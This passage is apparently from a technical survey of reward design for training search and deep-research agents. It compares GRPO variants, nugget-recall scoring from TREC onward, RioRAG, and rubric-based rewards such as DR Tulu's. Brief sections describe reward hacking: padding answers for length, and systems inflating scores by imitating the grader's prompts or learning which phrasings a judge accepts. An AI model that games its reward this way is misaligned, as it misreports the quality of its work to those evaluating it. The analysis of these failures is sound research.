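Rewarding wrong answers lets the model learn from the first group, but the advantage it assigns is large. The best wrong answer gets +1.51, nearly as much as a lone right answer would, and the update reinforces its whole text, including the wrong answer and the reasoning that led to it. Zhang and colleagues make a related objection to the rule that rewards every rollout. When few rollouts are right or many run out of space, as often happens early in training, some wrong ones score above the group's average.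 For example, suppose that one of eight rollouts is right and earns 1, another is wrong but has full coverage and earns 0.3, and the other six run out of space and earn 0. The wrong answer then gets an advantage of +0.41, even though the group includes a right answer to learn from.

This argument also applies to E-GRPO, but E-GRPO didn't fail in the same way in the same paper's results. At 128k, it averaged 30.5% over the four benchmarks with the smaller model and 38.4% with the larger, against 28.7% and 37.0% for GRPO. It scored below GRPO on BrowseComp and above it on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch. If credit for wrong answers were harmful in itself, E-GRPO should have fallen below GRPO, as C-GRPO did when it rewarded wrong rollouts as well as correct ones. The harm may instead come from giving CaRR's coverage credit to wrong answers. For instance, CaRR accepts any entity that fits the clues,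 so a wrong rollout can earn full credit for a consistent but mistaken chain, while E-GRPO requires the intended names.

The two teams also interpret reduced tool use in opposite ways. E-GRPO agents made fewer tool calls than GRPO agents during training, which Zhao and colleagues present as efficiency. Zhang and colleagues treat falling tool use under GRPO as a symptom of shortcuts. As with penalties on search calls, a drop in calls doesn't show whether the agent cut wasted searches or useful checks.

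### Credit at the turn where a fact appears

The dispute arises partly because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. With rewards for particular turns, a good search can get a different advantage from the wrong answer that followed it.

EG-GRPO, by Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, does this with a list of K claims for each question. One of their questions asks which journal published a study of African literature with "polyphony" in its title, and wraps this in clues about a tour and a film. Its seven claims include the year the Carpe Diem Tour ended, the continents it visited, the release year of *Lincoln*, and the journal that published the study by Ken Walibora. After the rollout, a judge model finds the first turn whose results support each claim. The reward for a turn is

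r = (claims first supported at that turn) / K,

so finding the same fact again earns nothing.

Suppose turn 2 supports two claims about the tour and turn 5 supports three about Walibora's study. Their rewards are 2/7 and 3/7. Each turn's return also includes later rewards, multiplied by 0.95 for each turn of delay, so that a search can get credit for helping later ones. Turn 3 therefore has a return of 0.95² × 3/7 ≈ 0.39, although it found nothing.

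The program then compares each return with those of other turns on the same question, preferably turns at which the agent had already established exactly the same claims. If too few such turns exist, it uses turns with the same number of established claims, and failing that, all turns on the question. The final advantage is

A = outcome advantage + 0.5 × step advantage,

with the step advantage limited to between −5 and +5. In a failed rollout with an outcome advantage of −0.58, a search with a step advantage of +2 gets −0.58 + 1 = +0.42. The model becomes more likely to repeat that search, while the tokens of a turn that contributed nothing can still become less likely. In a group where every answer is wrong, the outcome term is 0 and the step term does all the teaching.

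Luo and colleagues trained models of the same two sizes. Averaged over five benchmarks, EG-GRPO beat GRPO by 5.0 points with the smaller model and 3.6 with the larger. The gains on BrowseComp were much smaller, from 6.7% to 8.0% with the smaller model and from 10.3% to 11.1% with the larger. Raising the step weight from 0.5 to 1 lowered the smaller model's GAIA score from 45.9% to 37.2%, so too much credit for facts can make final answers less accurate here too. Tool calls again fell sharply under GRPO and more gradually under EG-GRPO.

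Their data also casts some doubt on whether all the listed claims are needed. In 320 training questions, the median coverage was 42% for correct rollouts and 26% for wrong ones. The gap supports using coverage as a signal, but if every claim were needed, correct rollouts should have established nearly all of them. They may have skipped claims they didn't need. In the polyphony question, for example, an agent can name the journal by searching for the study directly and ignoring the tour and the film. Rewarding claims like these then teaches the agent to check the question's clues, which is useful only if the clues single out the answer.

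Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, take a more cautious approach. They trace each supported fact to the step that first turned up the cited page, and adjust the outcome advantage A slightly at that step:

new advantage = A × (1 + c) if A is positive, and A × (1 − c) if it is negative,

where c is typically 0.03 per fact and never more than 0.10. With two facts, a search in the failed rollout above would go from −0.58 to −0.55. It stays negative, so STAMP never reinforces any part of a failure, but it penalises the useful steps less. Such steps are rare. In rollouts with wrong answers, 7.0% of steps turned up useful evidence, and even in correct rollouts 83.5% of steps turned up none. STAMP has no effect when every answer in a group is wrong, since A is then 0.

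STAMP raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp from 18.9% with plain GRPO to 20.9%. Applying the adjustment only to rollouts with positive advantages gave 20.1%, so also softening the penalties on failed rollouts added 0.8 points on BrowseComp. It added 2.3 points on the Chinese version of the benchmark and 2.0 on xbench-DeepSearch. All three gains are small.

*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) presents another step-level method, which rewards an agent for entities it newly retrieves and again for those it newly cites. With either reward removed, the method scored below GRPO on both versions of BrowseComp, so finding an entity and using it may need separate credit.

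### Each team's method wins its own comparison

Zhang and colleagues ran E-GRPO as a competitor to their own method, so the comparison deserves some caution. Later teams have since run C-GRPO as a competitor to theirs. The table gives BrowseComp accuracy for 30-billion-parameter models in all four papers:

| Comparison by | Before RL | GRPO | E-GRPO | C-GRPO | STAMP | EG-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
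| Zhao and colleagues | 10.8% | 12.3% | **12.9%** | | | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20.5% | 18.9% | 18.5% | **24.8%** | | |
| Xu and colleagues | 11.1% | 18.9% | 15.9% | 18.3% | **20.9%** | |
| Luo and colleagues | 9.3% | 10.3% | | 10.4% | 10.8% | **11.1%** |

In every row, the method the paper introduced scores best. C-GRPO beat GRPO by 5.9 points in its own paper, but elsewhere it scored 0.6 points lower in one comparison and 0.1 points higher in another. E-GRPO did worse than GRPO in both comparisons by other teams. Xu and colleagues' result is hard to interpret because they describe their version of E-GRPO only as rewarding the entity hit rate, so it may lack the original's full reward for a right answer.

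C-GRPO's lead may depend on the training questions. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO taught shortcuts that left the larger model worse at 128k than before training, and that C-GRPO prevented this. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised the score from 11.1% to 18.9%, so there was no such damage to prevent. Their questions were also simpler, and 40% had only one hidden entity, which left fewer clues to skip. If so, credit for thoroughness is most useful when a question has a long chain of clues but the model can reach the answer from the end of the chain alone.

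Chance may explain as much. STAMP's BrowseComp score changed a great deal with the limit on c: 17.9% at 0.05, 20.9% at 0.10, and 16.3% at 0.15, which is well below plain GRPO. A slightly larger adjustment, on the roughly one step in ten that receives any, seems unlikely to lower the score by 4.6 points, and BrowseComp is large enough that the choice of test questions can't easily account for the gap either. More likely, two training runs with nearly the same reward can end up several points apart. If so, most of the differences in the table are too small to rank the methods, and C-GRPO's 5.9 points, from one run of each method, are less decisive than they look.

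## Counting required facts in long answers

The methods in the previous section give credit for intermediate facts that lead to one short answer. A long answer can be scored by listing the facts that a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and counting how many it states. Nugget recall is the share of nuggets on the list that the answer states. Researchers had used such counts to compare systems for about two decades before RioRAG, described below, used one as a training reward.

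### Vital and acceptable nuggets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems. In 2003, its question-answering track added questions such as "What is a golden parachute?" The goal was to return as many relevant nuggets of information about a concept as possible (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004).

The Pyramid method (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) does something similar for summaries. It breaks several human summaries of the same material into "summary content units" and weights each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. Accounts differ on which idea came first. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes nuggets as a later formalisation of these units, whereas *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the units as a development of nuggets. The publication dates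 fit the second account better.

In *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees and Dang describe how an assessor judged answers by the facts they contained. The assessor read every system's answer to a question and listed facts, called nuggets, from those answers and from earlier searches. Each nugget had to be a fact whose presence in an answer the assessor could decide with a yes or no. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good answer must contain them. The others were acceptable, so an answer could include them but didn't have to. The assessor then marked which nuggets each answer contained, regardless of wording, and gave no extra credit for repeating one.

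### The length allowance

Recall alone would favour an answer that includes everything the system found. The usual remedy is to add precision, but nobody can count all the facts in a text in a consistent way. TREC used length instead. Each nugget in the answer, vital or acceptable, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision is 1 if the answer is no longer than its total allowance. Otherwise,

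precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length,

which simplifies to allowance / length. Recall is the share of the vital nuggets that the answer contains. (The overview's wording would also allow acceptable nuggets in the numerator, but recall could then exceed 1.) The final score gives recall three times the importance of precision:

F(β = 3) = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall).

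Suppose an answer of 900 characters contains three of five vital nuggets and one acceptable nugget. Recall is 3/5 = 0.6, the allowance is 4 × 100 = 400 characters, and precision is 400/900 ≈ 0.44. The score is therefore 10 × 0.44 × 0.6 / (9 × 0.44 + 0.6) ≈ 0.58. Here is how it changes with the length and content of the answer:

| Answer | Length | Recall | Precision | F (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
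| Original | 900 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Same nuggets, cut to the allowance | 400 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Same nuggets, padded | 1,800 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Same nuggets, padded further | 3,600 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| One more acceptable nugget | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| One more vital nugget | 1,800 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| One more vital nugget | 3,000 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Padding always lowers the score once the answer exceeds its length allowance, but only slightly. Doubling the length of the original answer lowers the score by 0.07, and a fourth vital nugget would offset the penalty for 2,100 extra characters. A system that isn't sure which facts are vital should therefore include many that might be.

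The scores were low and noisy. In 2005 the best system averaged 0.248, and a set of answers written by a person averaged only 0.299. Voorhees and Dang suggest that people disagree about which facts are interesting, although the human answers also lost credit for repeating information from earlier questions. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports that some groups submitted the same answers twice. In the worst case, the two copies received different scores on 12 of 64 questions, but their averages differed by no more than 0.012. Most of the errors cancelled out in the average, so the averages are more reliable than the scores on single questions.

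### AutoNuggetizer

TREC returned to nuggets in 2024 for its retrieval-augmented generation track. The track used 301 open-ended queries from Bing search logs and limited answers to 400 words. Writing a nugget list by hand took an assessor about two and a half hours per query, so Pradeep and colleagues built AutoNuggetizer to write the lists with GPT-4o.

First, a judge model selects documents that are at least related to the query. GPT-4o reads them in turn and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each. It then labels each nugget as vital or acceptable ("okay" in the track's own terms), and the program keeps the 20 most important. To score an answer, GPT-4o decides whether the text supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all. The main score is

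V_strict = vital nuggets with full support / all vital nuggets.

A_strict is the same for all nuggets. Neither has a length term.

One query asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Pradeep and colleagues print five of the automatic nuggets and GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer:

| Nugget | Importance | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | full |
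| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | none |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partial |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | full |
| The trade led to increased internal slavery | acceptable | partial |

On these five nuggets, V_strict is 2/4 = 0.5 and A_strict is 2/5 = 0.4. The paper also prints five nuggets from a list that a NIST assessor edited, with a person's verdicts on the same answer. Only one of these nuggets is vital, and it is the only one the answer fully supports, so V_strict is 1 and A_strict is 0.2. Both sets are extracts from longer lists, but they show how much an answer's score can depend on who wrote the list.

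### Ranking systems and ranking answers

Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ones for 45 sets of system answers to 56 questions. For 36 questions, assessors edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets, and for the other 20 they wrote their own. They then judged the answers without seeing any output from the model. Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts τ back into a share of pairs, ignoring ties. All figures are for V_strict.

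| What the two methods rank | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, against edited nuggets | 0.887 | 94% |
| Systems, against the assessors' own nuggets | 0.727 | 86% |
| Answers to one question, against edited nuggets | 0.490 | 75% |
| Answers to one question, with GPT-4o and the assessors both using the edited nuggets | 0.662 | 83% |

The drop from 0.887 to 0.727 is partly due to the smaller number of questions, since 20 of the questions with edited nuggets gave 0.826. Assessors who start from a draft may also produce a list that resembles it.

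The results in the first two rows are good enough for choosing between systems. The third row matters more for training, because GRPO compares answers to the same question. The method orders about a quarter of such pairs differently from human judges. The error rate in training could well be higher, because rollouts from one model are probably more alike than these answers, which came from systems built by different teams. Pradeep and colleagues consider the method inadequate for detailed debugging of individual answers.

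GRPO magnifies small judging errors, as it does small bonuses. If four rollouts each state six of ten vital nuggets and the judge wrongly credits one rollout with a seventh, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73. Random errors mostly slow training, since they cancel out over thousands of questions, as they do in a system's average. But if the errors always favour one kind of answer, they don't cancel, and the model will learn to produce that kind.

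GPT-4o differs systematically from the assessors in at least one way. With the edited nuggets, it gave partial support in 18.7% of cases and full support in 27.2%, compared with 6.6% and 35.6% for the assessors. V_strict gives no credit for partial support, so it is stricter when GPT-4o is the judge. A different model or prompt might behave differently.

### RioRAG

A nugget reward for the final text can teach a model to use the documents it has retrieved, which a retrieval reward can't. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model ten documents per question and varied only how they chose the documents. Using the reference nuggets to help choose documents gave the model considerably more of those nuggets than their automatic selection did, but its answers included no more of them. Having the model name the documents it had underused and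 then write a second answer raised V_strict by 0.086 over two passes, without new retrieval.

*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces RioRAG, which trains a model to use its documents in this way. Training uses 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for long explanations, without the human answers. For each question, software fetches a set of web pages, and the model writes its answer from them. The model doesn't choose its own searches, so the reward can affect only how it reads and writes.

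The reward takes three steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads each page separately and writes several key points, each one sentence long, using only what is on the page.
2. **Checklist synthesis.** The model merges the points from all pages into one list, dropping duplicates and anything irrelevant to the question.
3. **Coverage.** The score s is the share of the checklist that the answer states.

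Every item counts the same, with no distinction between vital and acceptable. If the answer's length l exceeds a threshold l₀, a decay term reduces the score:

r = s × exp[−k × ((l − l₀)/τ)^m].

Here τ is a length that sets how fast the penalty grows (not Kendall's τ), and k and m control the shape of the curve. The model's reasoning doesn't count towards the length.

With illustrative values of l₀ = τ = 500 words, k = 1 and m = 2, an answer that states 12 of 20 checklist items in 500 words earns 0.60. At 750 words the decay factor is 0.78, so an answer with 15 items earns 0.58. At 1,000 words the factor is 0.37, and an answer with 18 items earns 0.33. TREC's length allowance grows with every nugget found, but this threshold is fixed, so when a question needs a long answer, the answer can lose credit for useful material. With these values the decay is also much harsher than TREC's formula,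 where a new vital fact could make up for a lot of extra text.

Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO and tested on LongFact, a set of questions whose reference answers come with lists of facts. Fact recall is the share of those facts that appear in the model's answer, and information density is the number of facts relative to the length of that answer. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

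| Method | Fact recall | Information density |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, no training | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| Best method trained by imitation | 63.2 | 119.7 |
| DPO | 62.8 | 102.7 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 | 138.8 |
| RioRAG, checklist made from whole pages at once | 37.0 | 77.3 |
| RioRAG without length decay | 56.2 | 91.3 |
| GRPO with a 32B model scoring the whole answer | 54.7 | 97.2 |

The gain over the other trained methods is close to 10 points, and the higher density suggests that it didn't come from padding. On RAGChecker, a second benchmark, the lead in fact recall is smaller (66.3 against 62.6). Some improvement was likely because fact recall is close to what the reward measures, but training didn't use the reference facts.

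In a more surprising ablation, removing page-by-page extraction made the trained model do worse than plain RAG with no training. This result fits Wang and colleagues' argument that models miss key evidence when they have to judge against long texts, and it also means that a poor checklist can be worse than no checklist.

Removing the length decay from RioRAG lowered fact recall by 16.6 points, though one would expect longer answers to state more facts. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which the model raises its score through length instead of content. But they also report that the reward hardly changed as the answers grew, so the model seems to have gained little from the extra length. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, asking for 18 sentences instead of 12 didn't raise coverage either. It is unclear why the decay helped RioRAG so much.

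### A short answer as one nugget

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, propose a single reward for short and long answers. Each nugget is one criterion of a rubric, and the reward is a weighted average:

R = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of nugget i and vᵢ is the verdict on it. In their test on research reports, a vital nugget has weight 1 and an acceptable one 0.5, and the verdict is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The answer about African rulers would get

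(1 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 4.5 = 0.61,

compared with 0.5 under V_strict. The half credit helps to separate answers that would otherwise tie, which is useful under GRPO. Unfortunately it depends on the partial label, which GPT-4o used nearly three times as often as the assessors did in the TREC data.

The perfume question from earlier has only one nugget, "McComb, Mississippi", so the formula reduces to a single verdict, the same outcome reward that a judge model would give. For long reports, the sum has more terms.

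Running a large judge model on every rollout takes a lot of compute, so Ma and colleagues trained a small one, Search-Gen-V, with 4 billion parameters. They trained it to reproduce the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The table gives F1 averaged over the possible verdicts, treating Gemini's verdicts as correct. The last row covers only the 585 answers that exact match misjudged.

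| Test | Before training | Search-Gen-V | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2024 questions | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| DeepResearch Bench reports | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA answers that exact match misjudged | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

On the TREC questions, imitation alone had already reached 0.70. The trained model comes close to one almost 60 times its size, but it agrees with another model and may not agree with people. On 119 research reports, its nugget scores had a correlation of 0.7 with comprehensiveness scores that also came from a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

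For short answers, the verifier works best when it checks only the answers that exact match rejects. On the full HotpotQA sample, exact match alone had an F1 of 0.82 and the verifier alone had 0.77, but combining them this way gave 0.94. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.93 in the same role, so training the verifier mattered much more for long answers.

Ma and colleagues had not yet used the verifier to train a search agent, so the gains above are all in grading. They argue that nuggets make the reward resistant to hacking but have not yet shown it. RioRAG remains the evidence that training with a nugget count as the reward can improve a model's writing.

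### Errors and gaps in the source pages

Nuggets extracted from web pages can repeat the pages' errors. Suppose the question is "Who is Britney Spears?" and one page says she was born in Kentwood, Louisiana, where she grew up. RioRAG's extraction step must stick to the page, so this error can become a key point. If another page correctly gives McComb as her birthplace, the merging instructions suggest an item like "some studies suggest one thing, others another". An answer that gives both towns satisfies this item, but one that gives only McComb may not.

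The list can't include facts that none of the pages mention. Tu and colleagues measured a related effect in document selection. GPT-4o wrote ten sub-questions per query, and the program chose documents that covered as many of them as possible. The selection scored 0.702 on a ranking measure that rewards new nuggets when GPT-4o wrote the sub-questions from the query alone, and 0.672 when it wrote them from the top-ranked documents. Tu and colleagues explain that sub-questions written from those documents inherit the documents' errors and are limited to what the documents already cover.

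Search-Gen-V's nuggets come from a wider search. For each passage found, a language model rewrites the query with other names or conditions, and the program searches again until it finds nothing new. This should fill many gaps, but it takes one to two hours per question. A date check removes passages from the wrong period, but a false statement in a relevant passage from the right period can still become a nugget.

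A search agent retrieves different pages in each rollout. If the checklist came from each rollout's own pages, the agent could score well by finding one page with few facts and repeating all of them. RioRAG avoids this by using the same pages for every rollout on a question, and Search-Gen-V by using the same nuggets.

### False claims and contradictions

A nugget count measures only whether an answer includes what it should, so an answer that states all the vital nuggets has a V_strict of 1 even if it also states three falsehoods. TREC's older formula penalizes falsehoods only for their length. In the 900-character example above, adding a false sentence of 60 characters would lower the score by about 0.005, the same as adding a harmless sentence of that length.

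Search-Gen-V also doesn't penalize contradictions between paragraphs. It judges each paragraph separately, which makes long reports manageable for a small model, and keeps the best verdict for each nugget. A report that states a fact in one paragraph and denies it in another therefore still gets full credit for it.

Training on coverage didn't make RioRAG less truthful in the tests available. On RAGChecker, its rate of false claims unsupported by the pages was 20.9%, compared with 37.0% for plain RAG and 22.6% for the best of the other trained methods. Its facts came from the pages it was given, so stating more of them also meant inventing less. A model that can also write from memory might behave differently, because the reward gives credit for guesses that match a nugget and doesn't penalize wrong ones. Other rewards therefore check the claims themselves, or add criteria for style and analysis.

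Systems can also improve their scores by imitating the grader. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Crucible, a system that writes its own list of nuggets and then one sentence with one citation for each. On a TREC collection of report requests, its nugget recall was 0.584, against 0.177 for GPTResearcher, a more conventional research agent. When one version also checked its sentences with the evaluation software's own prompts, its score for citation support rose from 0.595 to 0.932. After inspecting the output, Dietz and colleagues believe the original citations weren't wrong, and they warn that the near-perfect score may come from using the same prompts for checking and grading. A model trained against a nugget judge can learn over thousands of rollouts which phrasings the judge accepts, even though it doesn't see the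 judge's prompts.

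## Checklist rubrics as rewards for research reports

A nugget count measures which facts a report states. People who ask for a research report usually also want the facts compared, the weak points flagged and their question answered. A rubric can cover all of this because its criteria can be anything a judge model can check in the text.

### Scoring a report

Shao and colleagues, who trained DR Tulu, score a report as

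S = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ (positive weights only),

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and vₖ is the judge's verdict: 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. A negative criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight, so a report with that fault loses points.

Suppose a town council asks whether to replace its old street lamps with LEDs, and an agent's report gets these verdicts:

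| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the expected energy saving | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Compares the purchase cost with the savings over the lamps' lifetime | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Explains which figures are uncertain | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends with a recommendation that the council can act on | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Recommends a supplier without good reason | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The score is 5.5/10 = 0.55. The divisor excludes the negative weight so that a faultless report scores 1. (Dividing by the sum of all the weights would give it 10/8 = 1.25.) A report that only recommended a supplier would score −0.2. Negative scores also occur in practice. ASearcher-Web-7B, one of the short-answer agents compared earlier, scored −13.0 on HealthBench, which has negative criteria for harmful responses.

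A nugget list is a rubric in which every criterion has the form "states that …". Only the first criterion in the table has this form. The others require a comparison, a caveat, a usable conclusion and restraint, and the judge may have to read the whole report to decide whether they are met.

StepFun dropped the verdict of 0.5 when training the 32-billion-parameter agent described in its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The developers first used the same three verdicts, but found that strong judge models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, when a criterion was "partially satisfied". This fits the TREC data, where GPT-4o and the assessors also disagreed about partial support. StepFun therefore counts a partly satisfied positive criterion as 0 and a partly committed fault as 1. Under these rules, the report on street lamps would earn (3 + 2 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The stricter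 rule removes a noisy verdict but produces more ties between reports that differ in quality. StepFun used PPO, for which ties are less of a problem than for GRPO.

### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria. ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of 101 research tasks, has 20 to 43 expert-written criteria per task. That is feasible for a test, but it would be very expensive for the thousands of questions in a training set, so developers generate most training rubrics automatically. For the question about street lamps, different methods might produce criteria like these:

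| Source | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | Covers the topic thoroughly |
| A model without sources | Discusses energy savings |
| A model with search results | States that LEDs would cut the lamps' electricity use by about half |
| A model that compares the agent's own reports | Explains that the lamps can be dimmed after midnight |

The second criterion is much weaker than the third, because a report can satisfy it with a passing mention or an invented figure. Shao and colleagues call a criterion "assertive" if it specifies what the report should state. They had a model with a search tool classify the criteria and fact-check the assertive ones. Only 22% of the criteria a model wrote without sources were assertive, compared with 56% of those written from search results and 52% of those based on the agent's own reports. Search also made the assertive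 criteria slightly more accurate, with factuality scores of 0.97 and 1.00, compared with 0.94 without it.

A precise criterion may still not matter to readers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou et al., 2026) trains a rubric generator on readers' choices. Sixteen experts compared pairs of reports on the same question, with three votes on each of 5,651 pairs. During training, the generator reads a question and writes a weighted rubric, and a judge model uses it to score both reports. The generator's reward is +1 if the report the experts preferred scores higher and −1 otherwise. Two further terms reward a valid format and a rubric that a judge model rates as sensible.

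They then tested how often each method scored the preferred report higher on pairs held out from training:

| Scoring method | Preferred report ranked first |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, no rubric | 60.3% |
| Rubric by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubric by Qwen3-30B, untrained | 58.5% |
| Same model, trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Same model, trained on preferences | 65.7% |

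The general rubric did no better than chance, partly because the researchers kept only the two best reports on each question, so the differences were subtle. More surprisingly, GPT-5 gained almost nothing from writing a rubric first. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper bound. A rubric could in principle do better, because each label is the majority of three votes and so is less noisy than a single expert's opinion.

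The differences between the rubrics grew when they served as rewards. Tongyi DeepResearch, running in a workflow that keeps separate notes, a plan and a draft, scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench before this training. It scored 42.9 after training with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with rubrics from the preference-trained generator. In a simpler agent loop, the same generator raised the score from 40.5 to 45.2. It seems odd that a generator that ranks only five more pairs in a hundred correctly produced more than four times the gain of GPT-5's rubrics. Repeated runs are needed to be confident of the size of the effect, but the result is a good reason to care about where criteria come from.

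### One training step in DR Tulu

DR Tulu's rubrics change during training, but each question has a set of persistent criteria that apply throughout. Before training begins, software runs a search for each question, and a model writes these criteria from the top ten results.

At each step, the agent writes eight reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, their search results and the current criteria, then writes up to five new criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones. Positive criteria describe strengths or newly found facts, and negative criteria describe faults. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report on the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the agent. Finally, the program removes every non-persistent criterion on which all eight reports got the same verdict. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their verdicts and keeps at most five.

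Here is a simplified example of such a step. It has four reports instead of eight, the program keeps two criteria instead of five, and every weight is 1 or −1.

| Criterion | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Standard deviation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent: gives the energy saving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | stays |
| Persistent: compares cost with savings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | stays |
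| Earlier step: covers maintenance costs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | removed |
| Earlier step: names a source of funding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 | removed |
| New, positive: explains dimming at night | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | stays |
| New, negative: recommends a supplier without good reason | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | stays |

With only the four older criteria, Report 1 would have the best score, 0.875, and an advantage of +1.41. With the new criteria added, the four reports score 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, and Report 1's advantage is −1. The criteria that GPT-4.1 writes after reading a group of reports can therefore change whether training encourages or discourages a report.

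Removing the maintenance criterion would not have changed the advantages at this step, because it adds the same amount to every report's score. Removing it only saves calls to the judge. But if later reports stop covering maintenance, the agent loses no reward until GPT-4.1 writes the criterion again. The rule also removes any criterion that no report satisfies, even if it is the most important on the list.

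Shao and colleagues showed the benefit of negative criteria by training a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. Some reports contained irrelevant Python code, which the initial criteria did not forbid. After GPT-4.1 added criteria against it, the code became less common.

### What DR Tulu gained

The final run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours, during which the agent went through roughly 9,000 questions 14.5 times. On the four report benchmarks, it scored as follows:

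| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 72.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 40.1 | 45.4 |
| Average | 53.9 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

Better citations account for 11.3 of the 16 points gained on ScholarQA-CS2, whose score is the average of four measures. Citation precision rose by 25.2 points, citation recall by 20.0, coverage of the benchmark's own rubric by 11.0 and answer precision by 7.8. DR Tulu's reward included a separate citation term for part of the training, but when one run was branched into versions with and without this term, the two ended with similar results. Results on the other three benchmarks, which have no separate citation score, improved by 6 to 15 points.

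The agent probably didn't just learn what a stronger judge already knew. When DR Tulu's starting model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the criteria and did the judging, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did both. StepFun also found that the quality of the criteria often mattered more than the strength of the judge.

Updating the criteria during training had a modest effect. Shao and colleagues compared the full method with a version that used only the persistent criteria. On average across three of the benchmarks (all but ResearchQA), the full method led by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The final run raised the same average by 12.4 points, so the criteria written before training probably account for most of the gain.

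### Five hundred steps with static rubrics

Shao and colleagues also compared three kinds of static rubric. They trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps with each:

| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average | Average without ScholarQA-CS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 | 48.5 |
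| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Model without sources | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 | 46.3 |
| Model with search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 | 48.0 |

The paper concludes that search-based rubrics work best, and they do have the highest average. But all three averages rose only because of ScholarQA-CS2, where even the general rubric gained 7.2 points. On average across the other benchmarks, every version scored lower than the model before reinforcement learning. The version trained with search-based rubrics fell least, by 0.5 points, but on ScholarQA-CS2 it scored slightly lower than the version trained with rubrics written without sources.

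The training questions are a likely reason. These runs used only OpenScholar questions, which are about scientific literature, like those in ScholarQA-CS2. The citation reward was presumably also on, since Shao and colleagues normally left it on for the first 650 steps in such experiments. If so, part of the gain on ScholarQA-CS2 may not come from the rubric.

Five hundred steps may also have been too few. In the final run, the first 1,000 steps produced 84% of the eventual gain on ScholarQA-CS2, but only 17 to 28% of the gain on the other benchmarks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that using search results produces better criteria, and even weaker evidence that 500 steps of this training produce a better research agent. It also doesn't show that static rubrics generally fail to improve reports.

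### Writing the question to fit the rubric

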